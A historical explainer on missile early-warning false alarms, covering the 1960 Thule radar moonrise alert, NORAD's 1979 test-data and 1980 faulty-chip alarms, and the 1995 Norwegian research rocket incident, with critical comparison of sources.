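# The NORAD false alarms of 1979–1980, the 1960 moonrise alarm and the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident

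## How do missile warning systems work, and why did the Moon set one off in 1960?

A missile early warning system consists of the sensors, computers and command posts that detect missile launches and report them to a country's leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union built such systems during the Cold War, when a nuclear-armed missile could fly from one country to the other in about half an hour. Several times between 1960 and 1995, these systems gave false alarms of nuclear attack. In 1960, the Moon set off an alarm at a new American radar in Greenland. In 1979 and 1980, computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that assesses whether North America is under air or missile attack, sent out false reports of Soviet missiles. In 1995, Russia's system identified a Norwegian research rocket as a possible American missile. Each time, officers had minutes to judge whether the warning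 was false.

### From sensor to command post

In 1980 Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American missile warning system for the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), satellites first detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars on the American coasts then look for SLBMs, the missiles launched from submarines. Several minutes later, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of large radars in the far north, should detect ICBMs, the long-range missiles launched from land.

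Computers use these detections to calculate the number of missiles and predict where and when they will hit. In 1980 the results went to four command posts: NORAD in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data directly to all four posts. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. SAC officers could therefore check some, but not all, of NORAD's output against the original sensor data.

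Warning systems pair satellites with radars under a rule called dual phenomenology, which holds that a real attack should show up on two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. Some sources in the atmosphere and on the Earth's surface give off infrared light much like a missile's, but a radar would find nothing there to track. Radars can also cause false alarms. On 3 October 1979 the radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system generated a false launch and impact report, although the rocket had no flame for an infrared satellite to detect.

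All this has to happen within minutes. Warning of an ICBM attack was about 15 minutes from BMEWS and perhaps 27 from satellites, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once top-secret Institute for Defense Analyses history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (study S-467, listed in some catalogues as S-468). For missiles from submarines near the coast, the radars of the time gave three to seven minutes. SAC planned around the shorter ICBM figure, and in the early 1960s it kept half its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes. It could send them up on a doubtful warning because it could call them back. Missiles could not be recalled, so launch on warning, which means firing them on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed, is irreversible. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, estimates that a president would have perhaps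 ten minutes to decide on it.

Designers of missile warning systems have to trade speed against certainty. A sensor that never misses a launch will also react to things that are not launches. This trade-off still exists. The Nautilus Institute (2026), working from a redacted US Strategic Command instruction, describes a regional warning doctrine that accepts possible false warnings to gain time.

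American command posts assessed warnings through a series of conference calls, each bringing in more senior people. Hart and Goldwater counted how often officers held these calls.

| Conference | Who takes part and why | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | Duty officers evaluate sensor data | 1,544 routine, 78 for possible threats | 2,159 routine, 69 for possible threats |
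| Threat Assessment Conference | Senior officers join, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and start steps to protect forces | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack Conference | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 | 0 |

The routine calls averaged about four a day in 1979 and nearly twelve a day in the first half of 1980. Each followed either a sensor's detection of something physical or a change in how operators had set up the sensors. Calls about a possible threat to North America came every four or five days in 1979 and more than twice a week in 1980. Almost all doubtful signals went no further than the first call. As of October 1980, nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference.

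### The alarm of 5 October 1960

Very little of this structure existed when the first BMEWS radar began work at Thule, in north-west Greenland. The first operational infrared satellite was eleven years away, and the second and third BMEWS sites, in Alaska and England, opened in 1961 and 1963. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force's declassified account, planners first proposed the system in 1955 but shelved it when the cost estimate reached $1.3 billion. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revived it within weeks. The new specification required the system to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena.

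Thule had four fixed antennas, each larger than a football field stood on its edge. They sent out two flat, fan-shaped radar beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A rising missile would pass through the lower fan and then the upper one. From the missile's position, course and speed, a computer could calculate its path and predict the point of impact to within about 300 miles. The full design also included tracking radars to follow suspicious objects and reduce false alarms, but budget limits delayed them, and Thule did not get one until 1961. NORAD's historical summary for early 1961 dates the site's first limited operation to 30 September 1960 and fully automatic operation to January 1961.

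On 5 October 1960, the site was five days old and had nothing to check its readings against. That day, the Moon rose in front of one of its antennas.

A radar measures distance by sending a pulse, timing the echo, multiplying the delay by the speed of light and halving the result. Thule's scanning radars had an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles, or about 4,600 kilometres, and an echo from that distance takes 0.031 seconds to come back. The radar can therefore send a new pulse every few hundredths of a second and assume that any echo comes from the latest one. That assumption fails for much more distant objects such as the Moon, which is about 384,000 kilometres away and whose echo takes roughly 2.6 seconds to return.

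Suppose, for illustration, that the radar sent a pulse every 38 milliseconds. By the time the first pulse returned from the Moon, the radar would have sent 67 more, the last of them 16 milliseconds before the echo arrived. If the receiver matched the echo to that last pulse, it would calculate a distance of about 2,400 kilometres, well within the zone where a Soviet missile would appear.

An echo from the Moon's distance would normally be too weak to detect, because echoes weaken with the fourth power of range. An object at 83 times the radar's maximum range returns a signal nearly 50 million times fainter than it would at the limit. But the Moon's disc covers some 9.5 million square kilometres, against perhaps a square metre for a warhead, which more than makes up for the loss. McManus (1996), a former Thule technician, says in the memoir *BMEWS* that the engineers had apparently not considered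 that their beams would reach the Moon and return to such sensitive receivers.

At NORAD's operations centre in Colorado Springs, this set off an alarm at level five, the highest on the scale then in use. The lower fan registered a penetration first, and the upper fan followed 20 minutes later as the Moon climbed. No ballistic missile rises that slowly, since its whole flight lasts only about half an hour. The officers had no second sensor to consult, but they had a plainer reason for doubt, because the computers predicted no impact points for the supposed missiles. Ray reports that NORAD treated the alarm as false for that reason. Wainstein and colleagues agree, and add that SAC did the same.

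Engineers then stopped Moon echoes from reaching the computer with a device called the "Moon Gater". According to McManus, it shifted the receivers' frequency every second and a half whenever operators expected the Moon to rise in one of the radar's sectors. A missile's echo returns within a few hundredths of a second, almost always before the next shift, but the Moon's echo arrives after at least one shift, when the receiver is tuned to a different frequency. The Wikipedia article *Thule Site J* gives the interval as two seconds and says NORAD's commander approved the device on 20 January 1961.

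Other false alarms followed. Test equipment inside the site and vehicles driving near the antennas produced false signals in a single fan, so crews moved the equipment into screened rooms and fitted suppressors to the vehicles. Satellites and their fragments then set off both fans at Thule and in Alaska, and engineers made another modification in July 1961 to fix this. They fixed each fault quickly, but only after it had caused alarms at an operating site.

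### Which of the popular details hold up

Later versions of the story are much more dramatic than the two official histories. The alert level is the best documented of the popular details, because Ray records it, but it was a level on NORAD's missile-alarm scale. Neither history mentions DEFCON 1, the highest state of readiness for US forces. The DEFCON 1 claim appears in Grugore's *How a computer glitch almost destroyed the world*, a forum post that summarises Annie Jacobsen's book *The Pentagon's Brain*.

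No official source gives the number of missiles in the false alarm, and none of the figures below is reliable enough to repeat as fact. In April 1962 the Washington Star, in *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, reported that the Moon had produced a false signal of one ICBM. Time, reviewing a CBS television dramatisation during the Kennedy years, gave "more than a hundred unknown objects". The forum post gives several hundred missiles, Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* gives dozens, and Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* gives nearly a thousand. McManus recalls "thousands of threat warnings". Some of these figures may count objects and others messages. The Moon is one object but returns an echo from every pulse that strikes it, so a count of objects would be far lower than a count of messages.

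The evidence for the "99.9 percent" certainty of attack is weaker still. Wright gives the figure without a source, the forum post credits it to Jacobsen, and it appears in neither official history nor in Time's account. Ray reports that planners expected the scanning and tracking radars together to have a "99 per cent detection capability" against a missile raid, meaning that the finished system would rarely miss an attack. The two figures are easy to confuse, so someone may have later garbled Ray's into a certainty that an attack was under way, but this is a guess.

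*Amerikai Magyar Szó* (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, reprinted an article from *The Nation* that includes a now-famous exchange. Air Marshal Slemon, the Canadian in charge of NORAD that day, asks where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is. An officer replies, "In New York City", which makes an attack look implausible. The exchange may well have happened, since the story was in print within about a year and had less time to be embellished, but the official histories explain the decision without it.

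The most dramatic accounts of the alarm contain errors. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960* quotes a book by Marc Ian Barasch in which aircraft take off and crews fuel missiles after an alarm from a Greenland radar named White Alice, but White Alice was a communications network in Alaska. McManus says the doors of Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's later underground headquarters, were locked for hours. In 1960, however, NORAD worked from a windowless three-storey building at Ent Air Force Base, and its hardened centre was still years from completion. McManus worked on a tracking radar that Thule did not acquire until 1961, so McManus's account of that night is probably second-hand.

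### Why a confident detector can still be wrong

The probability that an alarm means an attack depends on both the detector's accuracy and how likely an attack was beforehand, known as the prior or base rate. Accuracy describes only how often the detector raises an alarm when there is an attack and when there is none. So even if a computer at Thule had shown 99.9 percent, that figure would not have been the chance that missiles were coming.

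Here is an illustrative case, with invented numbers. Say the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, which is high, since it comes to nearly 4 percent a year. The system detects 99 percent of attacks, and on a day without one it raises a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time. Over a million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. On the other 999,900 days it would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

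P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

So an alarm from this excellent detector means an attack about 9 percent of the time.

The probability that an alarm signals a real attack depends heavily on the prior, which is how likely an attack seemed beforehand. During a grave crisis, an officer might put the prior at 1 in 100, and the same alarm would then mean an attack about 91 percent of the time. On learning that the enemy's leader is in Manhattan, the officer might lower the prior to 1 in a million, and the figure would fall to 0.1 percent. Slemon's reported question was therefore sensible. The same arithmetic supports Wright's worry that a glitch at a time of high tension could affect leaders' decisions.

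A second sensor has an even larger effect. If it has the same error rates and also raises an alarm that day, the original 9 percent rises to about 99 percent. This is the argument for dual phenomenology, and it holds only when the two sensors err for unrelated reasons. It also covers only errors that begin in the sensors. A computer further down the line can put missiles on a commander's screen when no sensor has detected anything, as happened at NORAD in 1979 and 1980.

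## Why did NORAD's computers report Soviet attacks in 1979 and 1980?

NORAD's computers reported Soviet attacks for two unrelated reasons. On 9 November 1979, engineers were using a simulated attack to test a new computer system, and the simulation reached the live warning displays. In May and June 1980, a failing chip put false missile counts into the routine messages that NORAD sent to other command posts.

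### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

The Air Force had begun work on the new system, 427M, in 1968 to upgrade NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that 427M had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. One segment handled messages to and from the sensors and command posts, a second worked out missile warnings, and a third tracked satellites. The Air Force had planned to have 427M fully working by 1976, but in 1979 NORAD was still testing it while relying on it for live warnings.

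NORAD's officers knew this was risky. They had asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money for one, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. On 9 November, part of a simulated Soviet attack crossed from the test into the live displays at NORAD. The system then automatically sent the warning to command posts elsewhere, as it would have in a real attack.

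NORAD's commander left open whether human error, computer error or both had caused the false alarm when he summarised NORAD's four-month inquiry in a letter to the Air Force's chief of staff (Hartinger, 1980). The inquiry, which worked much like an aircraft accident investigation, had focused on a device called the Message Generator Recorder, but even a final test in February 1980 could not reproduce its exact failure. Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake, but neither the inquiry nor anyone else has shown this. A tape may still have played a part, since the State Department told NATO allies that part of a test tape had gone out by mistake.

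Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote an account of the alarm for President Carter. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, recommended passing it on in a covering note, Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in less than a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none of them. Officers held a Threat Assessment Conference but did not move to the highest-level call, which brings in the president.

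Ten fighters had already taken off, and so had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, although neither Carter nor Brown was aboard. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also reacted. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown wrote in his memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any American nuclear force. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his account is safer to rely on because the memo was top secret and he had access to the commands' own reports.

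The figures for the alarm's length and size also vary. Brown wrote that officers judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that test data reached the live system for three minutes, and that NORAD took eight minutes from the data's appearance to assess that no attack was under way. The six- and eight-minute figures may differ because officers on the conference call reached their conclusion before NORAD gave a formal assessment.

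The heading of a 2020 National Security Archive collection also gives eight minutes, but according to the heading, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". This is very probably an error, and the heading may have lost a "no". It contradicts Brown's memo, and the Air Force Historical Foundation says NORAD reached the opposite conclusion at the end of the same eight minutes. If NORAD had decided that an attack was in progress, the next step would have been to call in the president, which nobody did. The heading also puts 1,400 missiles on the screens, far more than Brown's 200, but Brown counted only submarine-launched missiles, so both numbers could be right.

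### Brezhnev's protest

The story reached the press within two days. On 14 November the Soviet ambassador gave Carter a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Brezhnev called the false alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger" and was especially concerned by reports that nobody had told the president or the Defense Secretary about it at the time.

Carter's advisers disagreed about whether Brezhnev was sincere. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called the message the start of a propaganda campaign. He thought Moscow wanted to influence NATO's decision, due the following month, on new nuclear missiles for Europe. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought Americans could hardly fault the Soviets for worrying. He wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and was disturbed by how complacently officials handled them.

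Those who wanted a sharp answer prevailed, and in its reply of 4 December the United States called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that its forces were under reliable control. Moscow answered that it had raised the matter out of real concern and had not wanted a polemic. Its concern had some basis, because the alarm had sent American military aircraft into the air, and a Soviet officer watching them take off could not have known why.

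### Did Brzezinski get a phone call at 3 a.m.?

The best-known story about these alarms comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, who worked on the National Security Council staff and later became Defense Secretary. In Gates's telling, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he intended to phone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

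Gates blames exercise tapes that someone had put into the computer, so the National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979. That date is doubtful because officials behind the press report summarised in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) said the alarm had not seemed urgent enough to notify top government or military officials. The report places the alarm only in the "morning", which could in principle mean 3 a.m.

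The alarm of 3 June 1980 fits Gates's account better. It began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and the false counts that night included 200 and then 2,020 missiles, close to the two figures he gives. Odom also followed the Pentagon's conference call that night and described it as "eerie", according to the heading of the Archive's 2020 collection. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates Brzezinski's call to 3 June. The Arms Control Association gives the same date but attributes the alarm to simulation software, which caused the November 1979 alarm.

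Odom certainly took another early-morning call, when he joined a conference on the Mount Hebo radar's false alarm at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. He described it to Brzezinski in a memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). The radar had reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and Brown, but decided against it when no second radar confirmed the track. Odom found it "a very chilling experience" to wonder how to use the four or five minutes left. That alarm involved one missile, so it cannot be the source of the 2,200 figure, but it may have helped to blur the memory. The call to Brzezinski probably took place on 3 June 1980, if it happened as Gates describes.

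### Three false alarms in ten days

Brown told Carter about the 1980 alarms in a memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), written the day after the last alarm.

| Date | False displays | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles at SAC for six seconds; 9,000 at the alternate command centre in Maryland, about as briefly | No alert; NORAD began a technical investigation |
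| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 at SAC; 200, then 220 at the Pentagon | SAC crews started engines; an airborne command post took off in the Pacific; SAC's alert ended 33 minutes after the first display |
| 6 June | 2,000 at SAC; 6 at the Pentagon; 2,020 at the alternate centre | SAC crews started engines; SAC's alert ended after 17 minutes |

On 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, many more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC still sent its crews to their aircraft to start engines, its usual precaution when a warning was doubtful. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Six minutes after the first false report, 2,020 ICBMs appeared. The Pentagon's display stayed clear for another six minutes before showing 200 missiles. Soon afterwards it showed 220 ICBMs, all of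 which had supposedly already hit.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers had three reasons to reject the warning. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and command posts were seeing different information. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a Threat Assessment Conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also triggered steps to protect forces. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours. The president's airborne command post taxied into position near Washington but did not take off, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

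NORAD then set up its computers as they had been on 3 June and tried to reproduce the error. It also installed software, which *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) calls a "trap", to catch any false message. On the afternoon of 6 June the error came back, the trap failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. GAO appears to be mistaken in listing this among the Threat Assessment Conferences. A White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers contained the alarm below that level, and Brown and the two senators agree.

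### How zeros became missiles

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These test messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A small computer called a multiplexer put the data into this format. In the spring of 1980, it began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200. Each command post received different errors, so their displays disagreed.

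NORAD could not see any of this, because its own display received data by a route that bypassed the multiplexer, and it had no screen showing what it was sending out. When SAC called to ask about the missiles, NORAD's officers were looking at a correct display and could not tell that their own equipment was sending false data.

Investigators traced the fault to a 74175, a standard 46-cent chip that stores four bits, each a one or a zero. Computers commonly use four bits to store a decimal digit, with zero as 0000 and two as 0010, so one bit wrongly switched on could turn a zero into a two. This explanation is inferred from how such chips work, but it matches most of the false counts, which contain only zeros and twos.

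A single wrong bit does not account for the 9,000 missiles on 28 May or the 6 on 6 June, because it cannot turn a zero (0000) into a nine (1001) or a six (0110). More than one part of the chip may have failed, or there may have been another fault. An audit of over 3,000 wires in the system found wiring errors, although no investigator blamed them for the alarms.

The tests on the chip were not conclusive either. Ford Aerospace, one of the system's contractors, concluded that the chip was the cause, and four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on its pins as the reason it failed. But in July 1980 Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again. The whole system had repeated the error on 6 June, so the fault was real but intermittent. The chip is the best explanation, but the published evidence doesn't prove it.

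An error check could have stopped the false messages if the computer had calculated it before the data reached the faulty chip. In a simplified version, the sender divides the missile count by 7 and attaches the remainder, and the receiver repeats the division to see whether it gets the same remainder.

- **Check calculated before the chip:** the count is 000, so the remainder is 0. The chip then changes the count to 200. The receiver divides 200 by 7, gets a remainder of 4 instead of 0, and rejects the message.
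- **Check calculated after the chip:** the count is already 200, so the sender attaches a remainder of 4. The receiver also gets 4 and accepts the message as correct.

The second check can still catch errors that arise after the sender calculates it, on the telephone line for example, but not errors that were already in the message. After the June alarms, NORAD added a cyclic redundancy check, which applies the same idea to the bits of the whole message and covers it from end to end.

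### The repairs

NORAD first switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The command posts also kept a telephone line open at all times, so that officers could quickly tell one another about a false display. Longer-term changes followed:

- The messages that tested the lines no longer had any space for missile numbers, so a corrupted one could not look like an attack.
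- New software followed each warning through the system to make sure that the outgoing message matched the original data.
- NORAD gained a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that went off whenever it sent a real warning. Its commander had to release every warning.
- SAC's duty officers had previously alerted crews at any sign of attack. Under most conditions they now had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors first.
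- NORAD built a separate test site in Colorado Springs, at a cost of $16 million, so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system.

The new message format was probably the most important of these for preventing a repeat of June, because it removed the danger even if another chip failed the same way. The test site dealt with the cause of the November alarm, and later errors had shown why NORAD needed it. In November 1979 Brown had told Carter that a new rule against connecting the test computer without warning had made a recurrence impossible. Yet memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describe two more cases in which test data entered the system as real, on 5 and 6 March 1980. In one, a computer at a new radar site mistook a simulated target for a real one. In the other, someone at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong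 position. Officers recognised both errors at once, and no forces reacted. Eight days after the second error, Hartinger wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of the November alarm.

By July, Brown was more cautious and warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. GAO also found deeper problems with 427M. Eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices had shared the work, and only one of those offices was at NORAD. In 1970, the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had ordered NORAD to use standard military computers, which were not designed to process data as it arrived. NORAD had to postpone 49 missile warning requirements because the machines lacked capacity. The project ran $80 million to $100 million over budget, and in 1981 it was five years behind schedule.

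Hart and Goldwater thought the government's slow rules for buying computers made obsolete equipment inevitable. GAO found no evidence that those rules caused the delays or the false alarms. It blamed the alarms on faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. The delays probably contributed indirectly to the November alarm, because they left NORAD testing an unfinished system on equipment it was also using to watch for a real attack.

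## How close did the 1995 Norwegian rocket come to causing a nuclear launch?

The research rocket that Norway launched on 25 January 1995 probably never came close to causing a nuclear war. Russian radar operators reported it as a possible missile, for good technical reasons, but the alert ended after about ten minutes, and there is no solid evidence that anyone prepared to fire. It is still unclear whether President Boris Yeltsin heard of the alarm while the rocket was in the air, because Russia has never released an official account.

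### The launch and the missing notice

Norwegian and American scientists launched the rocket, a Black Brant XII, from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It had four stages, was 21 metres long and weighed about six tons. *How Boris saved the Kremlin* (Higgins, 1995) gives the launch time as 06:24 GMT. The rocket climbed to 1,453 kilometres, according to the US European Command (EUCOM). It fell into the sea near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, 24 minutes after launch. The next day, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Missile Attack’ on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995) reported Norwegian officials' statement that it had never come within 185 miles (300 kilometres) of Russia.

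Norway had launched more than 600 research rockets since 1962, but this was the largest. On 21 December 1994, its foreign ministry sent the foreign embassies in Oslo a letter about the launch. The letter described a four-stage Black Brant XII, listed where each stage should fall, and gave a launch period of 15 January to 10 February because the scientists had to wait for the right conditions. Norway also posted a notice for airlines and air traffic controllers, and on the day of the launch it radioed the time and place to ships.

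In *NATO EXPANSION*, a speech to the US Senate, Roberts (1998) claimed that Norway's letter about the launch "got lost in the mail". That is probably wrong, because by the day after the launch Russian officials had confirmed that Norway gave advance notice. Roberts also entered into the record a Washington Post article by David Hoffman, who reported that the letter got lost in the Russian bureaucracy and never reached the radar crews. Chatham House, a London research institute, cites a claim that Russia's foreign ministry failed to pass the letter to the military, but treats the question as unsettled.

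The letter most likely reached Russia's diplomats but not its radar crews. The military may instead have received it without noticing how much bigger this rocket was. The letter gave the number of stages but not the rocket's size or how high it would fly. Norway had also told the embassies they need not reply, so it had no confirmation that the right people had read it.

### Why the rocket looked like a Trident

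The radar at Olenegorsk, in Russia's far north-west, picked up the Black Brant rocket soon after launch. The radar could measure an object's position and speed but not its size or shape. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, compared the rocket's flight with that of a Trident, the missile carried by American submarines, and found that the parts of the two flights visible to the radar matched closely.

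Olenegorsk is roughly 700 kilometres from Andøya, and at that distance the Earth's curve hides anything below about 40 kilometres. The match came about in four steps:

1. The first and second stages burned out and fell away below the radar's horizon.
2. The third stage also burned out below the horizon, but its momentum carried it up into view. It trailed the rest of the rocket much as a Trident's spent first stage would.
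3. The fourth stage, still firing, had about the speed and altitude of a Trident's second stage.
4. The rocket dropped its nosecone at about the height and speed at which a Trident would.

Forden and colleagues thought it nearly certain that the radar's computers were programmed to raise an alarm at this pattern. General Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded Russia's radar forces, said shortly afterwards that civilian and nuclear missiles "look practically the same" early in flight.

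The rocket was heading north, away from Russia, and a real attack would involve far more than one missile. But its path crossed the route that American ICBMs would take to Moscow. A Trident missile could explode its warheads high above that route to keep Russia's radars from detecting the main attack or counting its missiles. Russian officers had little time to rule this out, because a Trident fired from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected it.

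### From the radar crew to the Cheget

The most detailed account of what happened next comes from Nikolai Devyanin, in Hoffman's Post article. Devyanin was the chief designer of the Cheget, often called the nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal that links Russia's leaders to their nuclear command system. By his account, the radar crew feared a reprimand for sending a false alarm, but also feared missing a real attack. They remembered the humiliation of 1987, when a German teenager, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square. A missile on this course could also have reached Russia's nuclear submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula in five or six minutes. The crew therefore reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination.

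A general on duty received the report on a terminal called Krokus and decided to pass it on, for much the same reasons. The report travelled through a communications network called Kavkaz and set off an alert on three Chegets, held by Yeltsin, Defence Minister Pavel Grachev and Mikhail Kolesnikov, chief of the General Staff. The three men spoke by telephone and followed the rocket on their terminals. Forden and colleagues cite later reports that Russia's leaders tracked it for roughly ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight, before ending the alert. By then the rocket was clearly not coming down on Russia.

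Devyanin knew how the equipment was supposed to work, but it is less certain how much of his account came from people who were there. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, gave a similar account in 1997, in which the computers automatically activated the system as far as Yeltsin's briefcase.

An activated Cheget lets its holder follow the warning data, consult the other two holders and give permission to fire, but it does not order a launch. The General Staff controls the launch itself, including the codes. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* therefore appears to be wrong to say that the Cheget holds the launch codes. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces, called the idea of a presidential "nuclear button" erroneous, because missiles cannot fly unless military crews carry out the order.

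According to one analysis that Chatham House cites, the president can order retaliation only after the early warning system sends a formal "missile attack signal" and radars confirm it. A report of one unidentified missile seems to fall well short of that. However, outsiders don't fully know how these safeguards work. Scholars disagree about whether a launch requires one Cheget or all three, and Hoffman reported that the General Staff can act on its own in some circumstances.

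Accounts also differ on whether the alert reached the nuclear forces. According to Smithsonian magazine, submarine commanders received orders to prepare for a nuclear response. Bruce Blair, an American expert on Soviet nuclear command, told Hoffman that a signal went out to the strategic forces to raise their readiness. Sokov wrote that the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews at missile bases. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that the Russians had gone on "some sort of" alert, though not a full strategic one. His wording is vague, but it suggests that American intelligence had seen an alert that fell short of preparations for war.

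### The most dangerous moment, or three out of ten?

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" in his 1999 book *War Scare*. He argued that no leader of a nuclear power had ever before opened a nuclear briefcase believing that a real attack might be under way. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, rated the danger at about three out of ten in an interview for Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020). Podvig thought the alarm had probably reached the early warning forces' command centre but was "highly unlikely" to have reached Yeltsin. He found it plausible that officials had staged a scene with the briefcase the next day.

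Podvig had not always thought so. In a 2000 article, he, Forden and Postol wrote that Yeltsin was directly involved in assessing the alarm. In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2004) wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. He cited his understanding of the system and conversations with unnamed people who knew how it worked as the basis for his later view. Their knowledge deserves some weight, but no published document confirms that the briefcase episode was staged.

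The main evidence on the other side is Yeltsin's statement to reporters the day after the launch that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time and had followed the rocket "from beginning to end" with his defence minister and generals. He was an unreliable witness. He suggested that someone might have been testing Russia's defences, although the Russian ambassador in Oslo had already called the incident a misunderstanding. Higgins noted that Yeltsin and the military described the rocket as small and hard to detect, although it was among the largest ever fired from Andøya and was full of radio transmitters.

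Yeltsin also had a reason to want publicity. The war in Chechnya was going badly, and he complained to reporters that the media kept calling the army weak. Kolesnikov made almost the same point, boasting that three stations had tracked the rocket. The newspaper Kommersant wrote within two days of the launch that the rocket had been useful for a propaganda counter-offensive. *Izvestia* reported in 1997 that the officers in charge of missile warning had their own motive, which was to delay a plan to put them under the Strategic Missile Forces.

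The first news reports, which also came from the Russian military, were false. At 4:15 in the afternoon, more than six hours after the rocket had landed, a military source told the Interfax news agency that Russian forces had shot down a combat missile. The dollar rose against the German mark, and a Norwegian bank telephoned the rocket range to ask if it was responsible. About 50 minutes later, a source in the air defence command told Interfax that the rocket's path had shown it would land outside Russia. Officers at the warning station later told *Izvestia* that they had quickly seen it was heading for Spitsbergen. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) is therefore wrong to say that Russian news did not report the incident for a week.

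These motives explain why Yeltsin talked about the briefcase, but he would have had them even if the story was true. The officers also had an interest in appearing calm and competent. Sokolov's remark that "we all found ourselves under stress" suggests that the alarm was real among the radar forces. It is still unclear whether it reached Yeltsin in time.

The danger of a launch depends more on what Russia's leaders could see and how they planned to respond. Forden points out in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that in 1995 Russia's satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock. If the rocket had been the start of a larger ICBM attack, the satellites should have detected the launches, so if Yeltsin was looking at his display, he must have seen no such attack. Forden nevertheless writes that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch everything it had, which is hard to reconcile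 with this analysis.

Russia's satellites could not detect missiles launched from the oceans, so Russia could not use them to rule out an attack by other Tridents. Forden and colleagues think this may be why the alert lasted as long as it did. This gap in coverage is the best technical argument for taking the incident seriously, but it shows only that Russia's leaders lacked complete information. They still had no sign of a second missile.

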